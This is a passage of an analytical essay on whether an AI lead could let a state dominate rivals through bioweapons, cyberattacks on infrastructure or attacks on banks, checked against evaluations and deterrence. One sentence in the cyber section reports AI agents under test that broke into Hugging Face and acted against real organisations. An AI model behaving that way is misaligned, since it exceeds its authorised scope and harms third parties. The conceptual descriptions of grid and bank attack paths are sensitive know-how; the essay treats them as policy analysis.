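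The risk of blowback did not stop the programme from working on contagious agents. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme prepared such agents for missiles aimed at American cities. Historians treat some of his claims with caution, but a planner who expects a nuclear war to destroy his country anyway has little reason to worry about an epidemic afterwards.

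Alibek also wrote that he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme until he toured American sites in 1991. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, saying that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Both governments had excellent laboratories, but they drew opposite conclusions about biological weapons, and the Soviet Union misread the United States for two decades. A government that saw a rival pull ahead in AI-driven biology could make the same mistake, whether the rival was China or the United States.

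However, the Soviet record is poor evidence that biological weapons would bring dominance. The programme had money, secrecy and many years, but it never gave Moscow the power to impose its will on anyone. The record is better evidence that a lead in AI could tempt a state to build biological weapons it has no sensible plan to use, and so risk accidents.

The convention would do little to expose such a programme. It has no inspectors, and negotiations over a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. It also permits defensive research, which can look much like preparation for an attack. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. The Soviet programme was finally exposed by defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who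 fled to Britain in 1989, and then Alibek three years later. If AI cut the staff a programme needs from tens of thousands to a few hundred, fewer people could defect and expose it.

### Screening, detection and vaccines

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biology favours attackers, because a pathogen multiplies while scientists are still working on a cure. The counterargument is that AI also speeds up countermeasures, some of which work before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

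Screening aims to stop attackers from acquiring what they need. Most suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders against databases of dangerous sequences and ask about the customer. Gammack, a supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that these checks are largely voluntary and that a company that skips them may win the order. He adds that AI can design sequences that look unlike anything in the databases. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

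In November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded life scientists in the United States to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that screen orders with government-verified tools. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the rule does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Critics quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, add that the policy does not apply abroad or to machines already in use. However, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, had argued in August, before the policy appeared, that foreign suppliers might adopt screening for commercial reasons if the United States made it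 a condition of access to its market.

All this concerns terrorism. A state, however, can make its own DNA, so even universal screening would barely slow a great power. Its rivals would have to rely mainly on detection and treatment.

Faster vaccine design alone would have saved almost no time against COVID-19. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but the first American authorisation of any COVID-19 vaccine came eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. To make vaccines available much sooner, AI would have to shorten clinical trials or find ways to prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance. The aims of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab include vaccine research and preventing weapons development. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised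 by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

An attacker's work also has slow stages, but the attacker can complete them in secret before the defender knows of any threat. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right about the first months of an outbreak, at least where the defence depends on a cure developed for the specific pathogen. Their argument applies less to measures that work against many pathogens at once. Routine sequencing of hospital and sewage samples can reveal an unfamiliar agent early, and stockpiled respirators and cleaner indoor air reduce its spread even if no one has identified it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness because they help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. A rival months behind in AI can buy most of this protection now, without first matching the leader's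 models.

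## Attacks on infrastructure through computer networks

A cyberattack largely avoids blowback, because software written to disrupt one company's power stations will usually not work on the attacker's own. It also needs no new factory, so a lead of a few months might be long enough to carry one out. It is unclear how long the damage would last and how many places an attacker could hit at once.

### From a software flaw to a power cut

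Suppose a state wants to cut off a region's electricity. Its hackers first enter the power company's office network through a software flaw or with an employee's stolen password. From there they have to reach a second network of industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and switch circuit breakers. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, and careful companies keep it apart from their office computers. The hackers also need to understand the particular plant, because a command that stops a pump at one site may have no effect at another.

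Turning off the power does little lasting harm if staff can drive to the substation and turn it back on. An attacker who wants to do more has to break machines that take months to replace, or keep undoing the repairs. An attacker who wants to hurt a country rather than a district has to succeed at many companies before the first victims warn the rest. Water systems pose much the same problems for an attacker. A telephone network is easier to attack because computers provide the service, so the attacker doesn't have to manipulate industrial equipment.

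### What AI has done in tests

AI is now good at finding security flaws. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many critical systems whose security has been deliberately strengthened ("hardened"), or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer.

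An outside test had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes 226 challenges on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's designation unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

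The best public evidence on how well AI models can move through a network comes from UK AISI, which builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

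AISI also tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, but AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so its tasks are nearly too short to measure the newest models.

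If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a country four to seven months behind could handle tasks between a third and a little over half as long as the leader's. On a particular target, though, a gap of that size can mean that the leader's model succeeds every time and the follower's never does. AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, at most a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

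AI agents have also broken into real systems by accident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the company Hugging Face during a test, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents under evaluation acting against real people and organisations. These incidents are evidence that agents are capable of such attacks, but not that any adversary plans to carry them out.

### What the test networks leave out

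Zero Energy had automated protection software but no security team to respond to an alarm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into. Despite its name, the range represents a research company, not a power plant.

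Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also saw no evidence in it that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and larger budgets or human guidance could improve on it.

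The evidence for AI's abilities is weakest on stealth. Irregular found that Astra succeeded at 52 percent of evasion tasks, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was much better at almost everything else. Earlier in 2026, the NCSC observed that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Models tested for *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also left warning signs when they faced defences. Poor stealth matters most to a state that wants to hide inside a hundred networks for a year before a war, and less for a single strike, because a noisy attack that takes 15 hours may still finish over a holiday weekend.

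There is even less evidence about attacks on industrial equipment. AISI has one range built around such equipment, Cooling Tower. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of that network and never properly reached the industrial part. The newer version completed the whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI describes its two early ranges as small and undefended, and both give the attacker a foothold at the start. A simulation also can't show whether a real turbine would break, or how quickly engineers would repair it.

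### Ten targets at once

A national attack is much harder than an attack on one company, but how much harder depends on whether the attacker needs to disable specific targets. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of disabling any given target, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of disabling all of ten chosen targets is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. If it attacks thirty targets and needs to disable any ten, its chance of success is about 99.9 percent, because it disables eighteen on average.

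A government that wants to frighten a rival's public can settle for disabling whichever systems it can, but one that wants to cut a rival's leaders off from their armed forces has to disable every communication link it targets, because a single working link may ruin the plan.

Real targets often run the same software, so their fates are linked. In the extreme case, one flaw opens every target or none, and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting them all. A milder case might be that half the time the defenders have missed a common flaw and each target falls with 90 percent probability, while the other half they have fixed it and the figure is 30 percent. The average for a single target is 60 percent throughout:

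| Link between targets | All ten chosen targets | At least ten of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Partial | 17% | 71% |
| Complete | 60% | 60% |

Shared software therefore helps an attacker that needs everything and hurts one that needs only some.

A lead in AI would help mainly by raising the chance of success at each target. If that chance rose from 60 to 95 percent, the chance of disabling all ten independent targets would rise from 0.6 to 60 percent. But the leader would have to know that its chance at each target really was 95 percent, because at 80 percent the plan would work only 11 percent of the time. Testing on live targets to find out could reveal the plan.

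An attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 showed how many sites a common weakness can expose. Hackers changed the settings of internet-connected refrigeration controllers and heated freezers in about 700 stores (The Business Times, *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*). Prosecutors said the attack also started fires (Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, 2026). Much of the affected equipment came from one Danish manufacturer, Danfoss, but a single flaw may not explain the whole attack, since at least two affected stores used another maker's devices (Poireault, *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, 2026).

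Nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack, and it could have been done without AI. The damage was widespread but not severe. One store manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day, but he threw away €3,000 worth of food and expected to need nearly a week to restock.

### What states have managed so far

Three state operations give a sense of what skilled people have achieved, mostly before AI could help them:

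| Operation | Scale | Preparation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges at one uranium enrichment plant | Years | Iran replaced the machines within months |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Three regional companies and about 225,000 customers | At least six months | Power returned within about six hours, but some manual operation lasted for months |
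| Volt Typhoon, United States, disclosed in 2023 | Organisations in communications, energy, transport and water | At least five years inside some networks | No known outage |

Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and the 2015 attack to Russia. American officials say Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. The Chinese government denies this.

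Stuxnet did physical damage, but only at one plant, and its makers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. Volt Typhoon got into many organisations, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of that access would lead to an outage. Russian hackers cut power in Kyiv again in December 2016, for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to cause physical damage but failed because of their own mistakes.

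States have so far had to choose between gaining access to many sites and doing severe damage to a few, because adapting an attack to each site takes so much skilled labour. AI could remove that limit. A leader with 10,000 expert agents could assign ten to each of a thousand plants, where they could study every manual and network diagram they stole. However, some of the information they needed would exist only on paper or be known only to staff, and the agents would have no spare plant to rehearse on.

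### Slow patching and early access

Infrastructure companies are slow to install patches, the software updates that fix known flaws. Their controllers may run for decades, and an operator can't shut down a water plant every time a supplier issues an update. Suppliers also eventually stop issuing updates, as Danfoss had for most of the affected refrigeration equipment. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that some older operational systems cannot support modern security controls.

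By May 2025, attackers needed only days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, and AI could reduce that to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours. But a plant that installs patches only at its yearly shutdown leaves a newly published flaw open for six months on average.

Six months is longer than many estimates of the gap between the best AI models and their followers, so such a plant is exposed to every capable state, and perhaps to criminals with open-weight models, whoever leads in AI. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly blames vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find at scale. He considers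 China the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. A lead in AI would matter more against well-defended targets, where a follower's model would fail.

Defenders have some advantages too. AI companies can give them the strongest models first, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). This head start lasts until attackers get comparable models. Open-weight models now trail by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from the six to ten months that AISI measured for those released in most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

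Within that window, writing patches should not be the main obstacle. In August 2025, much weaker AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws in a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA and patched 43 of them, at an average of about $152 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. But that price doesn't include testing the patch at a power station, finding a time to install it, or replacing a controller that can't accept it.

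In the long run, software may favour the defender. A developer can search its own code with AI before release and fix a flaw once for every customer, while an attacker can use only what the developer missed. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects security to end up far better than it is now, but only after a painful correction in which AI reveals more flaws than organisations can handle. He predicts in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* that companies unable to use AI for defence will suffer most.

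The dominance argument holds only if the leader's attackers stay ahead of the rival's defenders during that transition. Early access could help them do so, because OpenAI decides who qualifies as a vetted defender, and a Chinese grid operator probably would not. The operator would still benefit from public patches for widely used software, but a leader that found flaws in Chinese industrial equipment could keep them secret. A planner in Beijing therefore has reason to see a US defensive programme as part of an American lead.

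### When an outage becomes deadly

Most power cuts kill few people. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for a day or two, and a later study attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to it. In February 2021, Texans lost power for days in freezing weather, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm and its effects. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some homes waited nearly a year for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, in a population of about 3.3 million.

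At Puerto Rico's death rate, a similar disaster across the whole United States would kill about 300,000 people. A cyberattack might kill fewer, because it would leave roads and houses intact. But the mainland could send Puerto Rico fuel, generators and repair crews, and far less help would be available if the whole country lost power, so the toll might also be higher.

Mass death would therefore require an outage that lasted for weeks or months over a large area. Hospital generators would run out of fuel, water pumps would stop, and food deliveries would fail because suppliers could not refrigerate goods or take payments. Extreme heat or cold would make this worse. An attacker could keep the power off that long only by regaining access faster than engineers could block it, or by destroying equipment they could not quickly replace. Large transformers are the obvious worry, because manufacturers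 build them to order and can take two years or more to deliver one.

Software can destroy heavy machinery, as engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 when they wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent to its controls. No state or AI has publicly demonstrated anything close to destroying hundreds of transformers at once, which would require getting past protective devices that differ from site to site and sometimes have no network connection. A superintelligence might manage it, but operators can prepare by storing spare transformers, keeping manual controls and practising how to restart the grid after a total blackout.

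Russia has some of the world's most experienced grid hackers, yet from 2022 it relied mainly on missiles and drones to try to keep Ukraine's power off. The strikes destroyed transformers and power stations, which its malware had never done. Ukrainian engineers still kept restoring supply, with rationing and equipment donated from abroad.

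## Attacks on banks, payments and markets

Banks and markets run on software, so an attacker could damage them badly without breaking any machinery. They also depend on confidence. Even a bank whose assets exceed its debts can fail if all its customers try to withdraw their money on the same day. Finance therefore looks like an easy target for a state that leads in AI.

### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone has argued in detail that a decisive AI lead would enable a financial catastrophe. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He suggested that the American defence budget would not protect the country, but he described no attack on markets. The economist Jon Danielsson's *AI and financial stability* (2025)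 gives such attacks one line in a list of malicious uses of AI, next to fraud and terrorism.

The fullest account of such an attack comes from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. In the worst, a hostile state obtains a frontier model, uses it to break into the systems that handle payments and complete trades, and prepares a disinformation campaign. When the state fears that the model is about to leak, it attacks early with whatever access it has, then deliberately leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. The attacks cause severe, lasting damage to the EU's financial sector.

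But the attacker in that scenario is a "second-tier" cyber power, rushing to act before its advantage expires. In another ESRB scenario, the leaders, a few highly capable states, keep the best models to themselves and use them to spy on large banks and central banks, while the financial system keeps working. That is a sensible guess about incentives, since a state spying on a rival's banks would lose its source of intelligence if it crashed them. The fullest official account of a financial catastrophe therefore gives little support to the idea that an AI leader would cause one.

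### From one bank to many

Trouble at one institution can become a general crisis in several ways. Depositors may withdraw money from other banks that resemble the victim, and banks may stop lending to one another because they can't tell which borrowers are in trouble. Falling prices can also force investors to sell. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, has borrowed $95 million to buy them, and may hold bonds worth at most 20 times its own capital. If the bonds lose 3 percent of their value, they are worth $97 million and the fund's capital falls from $5 million to $2 million. It may then hold only $40 million of bonds, so it has to sell $57 million. If many funds do this at once, prices fall again.

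*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) finds, using a game-theoretic model, that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying weaknesses such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash. An investor who expects others to sell does better by selling first, and AI lets everyone act on that expectation sooner.

The damage from a cyberattack also depends on the condition of the financial system at the time, which Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the "double coincidence". If markets are fragile for one month in every three years, an attack at a random time has about a 3 percent chance of falling in such a month. An attacker could improve those odds by waiting inside banks' networks for markets to become fragile, but it might have to stay hidden for years, and tests show that AI has made the least progress in stealth.

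### Stopping payments

Banks pay one another through a small number of shared systems, many of them run by central banks. If one of these systems stops, a bank that is waiting for money may be unable to make its own payments, and its creditors then run short too. Firms with plenty of assets can default because they have no cash that day.

This nearly happened in November 1985, when a software fault left the Bank of New York paying for government bonds that it could not deliver to buyers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the bank soon fixed the fault. In November 2023, ransomware hit the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank, and left the brokerage temporarily owing another bank about $9 billion. ICBC provided the money needed.

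*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), cites two more recent failures, at the Bank of England in 2023 and in the euro area's TARGET system in February 2025. According to the note, both disrupted core markets, but neither caused a financial crisis. To cause one, an attacker would have to disable the main system and its backup together, and break in again as engineers restored service. AI could help by supplying enough skilled labour to attack the central system and dozens of banks at once.

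### Falsifying balances

Altering a bank's records could do more harm than deleting them. Staff would notice missing records at once and restore a copy, but if an intruder had changed a few accounts every day for three months, the recent copies would be wrong too, and the bank would have to work out how far back to go for one it could trust. Customers would withdraw what they could, and other banks would stop lending to it because it could not say what it owned. No such attack on a large bank is publicly known.

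The main obstacle is that financial firms keep overlapping records. When one bank pays another, the sender, the receiver and the payment system's operator each record the transfer, and they compare their records. A lasting forgery would have to change all three records consistently, in systems built by different companies. Many American banks also store a protected daily copy of customer accounts under an industry program called Sheltered Harbor.

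A superintelligence might make more difference here than in any other kind of financial attack, because the work requires detailed knowledge of many unfamiliar systems. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) says that closed, industry-specific software is harder to target than open-source software. However, Adrian and colleagues note that AI can find flaws in old code written in languages that few human attackers know. These claims are compatible, because attackers can't use AI to search code they don't have, but once they steal it, its age and obscurity offer little protection.

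### Moving prices and starting runs

A state could also try to crash a market by selling heavily or spreading false news. The official US report on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 traces it to one firm's automated sale of 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when investors were already nervous. The Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, but recovered most of its sudden losses within about 20 minutes. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The fall was too brief to force the volume of sales seen in a general crisis, and nothing about the companies had changed.

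On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost about $136 billion in value but recovered within minutes, after the Associated Press and the White House denied the story. AI could forge more convincing reports and spread them through many channels at once, but reporters can quickly check whether there has been an explosion at the White House.

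False news about a bank is more dangerous because it can cause a run that makes it true. The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows how fast a run can happen, although the news in that case was accurate. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. According to the Federal Reserve's review, customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, together about 85 percent of deposits. Deposit insurance did not cover most of that money, and many customers were technology companies with the same investors.

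The panic spread to other banks with large uninsured deposits. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic failed in May. The government helped prevent a general collapse by protecting all deposits at the first two banks, as did the Federal Reserve by offering to lend banks the full face value of their bonds, which was higher than the market price.

A sound bank facing a false rumour could publish its accounts and borrow from the central bank. AI would therefore be more useful to an attacker for finding banks with real hidden losses and choosing when to expose them than for spreading false rumours. Adrian and colleagues similarly expect coordinated disinformation to do the most harm in markets already under stress.

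### Stealing on a large scale

In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computer systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its dollars. Five orders worth $101 million went through. Bangladesh recovered $20 million after a bank queried a misspelt name, but the other $81 million reached the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer. The theft did not cause wider financial damage because Bangladesh's reserves of about $28 billion could absorb the loss.

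North Korea has since found cryptocurrency easier to steal. United Nations experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks that took about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Bybit borrowed from other cryptocurrency firms and kept paying its customers, and ordinary banks had little money at risk.

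American banks have more than $2 trillion of their own capital, so wiping it out would take over a thousand thefts of that size. A panic would start long before then, especially if the thefts hit many banks in one week, but a thief who wants to spend the money needs the financial system to keep working.

### What officials said about Mythos

Official concern about AI changed in 2026. Adrian and colleagues describe a November 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The report treated cyber risk as one of four AI-related weaknesses, along with dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together and unreliable models. The FSB's 2025 follow-up was about monitoring how financial firms adopt AI.

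Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, just before the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank. Policymakers had expected to talk about war in the Middle East, but the model dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

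In May, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority said jointly that current models' cyber capabilities exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at lower cost (Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The Bank's July stability report described "a significant increase" in risks from cyber and operational weaknesses (AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*). By the end of August, FSB (2026) called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

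Bessent told Congress that the US Treasury began talking to large banks about AI risks in March 2026. Those talks contribute to Project Gold Eagle, which he described as a clearinghouse for lessons about resilience (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

Officials worry mainly about the scale of attacks. Adrian and colleagues expect AI to exploit the same flaw at many firms at once rather than invent new kinds of attack. A year before Mythos, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argued that AI works through existing weaknesses and does not appear to pose a fundamental threat to financial stability. The ESRB is more worried. It says no fully effective way to reduce the risk exists yet and expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term, though it thinks defenders will probably benefit more in the end.

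*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimates that a full attack using Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing. An attack would cost about a fifth as much with several rival frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with models such as DeepSeek. These costs are per attempt, and a cheap model may fail many more times. Even so, such low costs suggest that the growing danger to banks comes from many attackers rather than from one leading state.

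A lead could still matter if it determined who received the best defences. The ESRB reports that EU institutions got only partial access to the newest cyber models, and that Anthropic then withdrew that access, citing American export controls. This left European banks exposed to decisions made in an allied country.

None of these assessments estimates the probability of a general financial collapse. They give good reason to expect more frequent attacks on banks, but much less reason to expect an attack that the authorities couldn't contain.

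### Halts, reversals and emergency loans

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, again if it falls 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. A halt helps when traders need time to check a false report. It does much less if nobody trusts the records, and a long closure prevents firms from selling assets to raise cash.

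Reversing transactions has limits too. Exchanges can cancel trades, but large payments between banks are usually final by law, so that the recipient can safely spend the money. Bangladesh had to pursue its stolen money through foreign authorities and courts. Most cryptocurrency networks have no operator who can cancel a transfer.

Emergency lending by central banks is the strongest safeguard, because a central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs. On 12 September 2001, the day after terrorist attacks damaged New York's financial district, the Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion, when it normally lent well under $1 billion. But emergency loans have to arrive in time, and Silicon Valley Bank had not made the arrangements it needed to borrow quickly. Loans also can't restore lost records or reach banks through a payment system that attackers have disabled.

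An attacker that wanted to cause a catastrophe would therefore have to disable the systems of both the central bank and commercial banks for days. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that disruptions to payment and trading platforms can be hard to detect and undo. A well-prepared attack on both the central bank and commercial banks could be very damaging, but it would be much harder to carry out than any attack in the public record.

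### Who has most to lose

China would suffer badly from a financial crash that it caused. In 2009, after a financial crisis that began in the United States, Chinese exports fell 16 percent, and a Chinese official estimated that about 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs. China held close to $700 billion of US government bonds in late 2025. Its banks also use the same dollar markets as other banks, as the ransomware attack on ICBC showed.

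This restraint would weaken in a war. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If China expected the same treatment in a war over Taiwan, it would have less to lose by launching a financial attack.

A successful attack on Chinese banks could also hurt American lenders and suppliers. But Washington can already do great financial damage legally by barring foreign banks from using dollars, so an American lead in AI would add less to its financial power than to its other weapons. Chinese planners may worry more about sanctions than about cyberattacks on bank records.

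States under heavy sanctions have less reason to avoid attacking the financial system. American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over attacks between 2011 and 2013 on 46 companies, mostly banks. The attacks flooded websites with traffic and locked out hundreds of thousands of customers, but they did not corrupt accounts or stop payments between banks. North Korea has few legal ties to world finance, but it steals cryptocurrency and so has a reason to keep cryptocurrency markets open.

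The two countries leading in AI have the most to lose from a financial crisis, and the states with the least to lose are well behind them. A deliberate crash in peacetime is therefore one of the less plausible uses of an AI lead. The ESRB's scenario assumes instead that a weaker state has a powerful model, so the theft or spread of models may matter more to banks than who built the best one.

### Decline without an attack

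A country could also lose economic weight without an attack on its banks if, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, growth shifts over several years towards states with more AI labour. Emergency loans would help only briefly, because investors would have good reason to value the declining country's companies less. The country would need to use AI more productively itself, and better cybersecurity would do little to reverse the decline.

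Espionage could speed up the decline. In ESRB's spying scenario, European banks lose market share because foreign competitors know their plans.

Markets could also crash over AI with no foreign state involved. The FSB warns that high prices for AI-related investments, combined with more borrowing to buy shares, could amplify a future fall. If prices fell during a dispute with a rival that led in AI, a government could mistake an ordinary correction for an attack.

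## Whether the threat of retaliation would still restrain the leader

A state that attacks a nuclear power risks nuclear retaliation. It avoids retaliation only if the victim cannot tell who attacked, judges the damage too small to justify a nuclear war, or has lost the weapons it would need to strike back.

### Knowing whom to punish

Pathogens and malware are harder to trace than missiles. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI did not name its main suspect, a scientist at an American army laboratory, until 2008. American intelligence agencies still disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 five years after it appeared.

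Investigators usually trace cyberattacks faster than biological attacks. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later, and the United States responded with sanctions. A market crash might be the hardest to trace, because investigators would first have to establish that anyone had caused it.

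AI could help an attacker plant false clues, but a large AI lead would itself make the leader a suspect. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the victim of a surprise nuclear strike could reasonably suspect the most advanced state, since only that state could expect to survive retaliation. The same reasoning would apply to a pathogen or cyberweapon that nobody else could have built. But the victim could wrongly blame the leader if a third state or a terrorist group staged an attack that looked like the leader's work.

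### What nuclear powers say they would do

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear review that it might use nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians or infrastructure. The 2022 review kept the option for a narrow range of such attacks. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear reply to an attack with any weapon of mass destruction, and to attacks on facilities it needs for nuclear retaliation. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, taken literally, rules out a nuclear reply to a pathogen or a blackout, though *The Manhattan Trap* notes that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on the promise.

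Governments have also threatened conventional responses. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence, but that it would decide case by case. Such threats would do less to deter a leader whose AI had given it much stronger conventional forces.

These policies are vague on purpose, because with a precise threshold an attacker would know how much it could do safely. But the vagueness also weakens the threat. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the victim will identify it in time and, if so, a 20 percent chance that the victim will use nuclear weapons. The attacker then faces a 10 percent risk of nuclear retaliation. That should still frighten a government with a modest aim, but one that expects to lose a war anyway might accept it.

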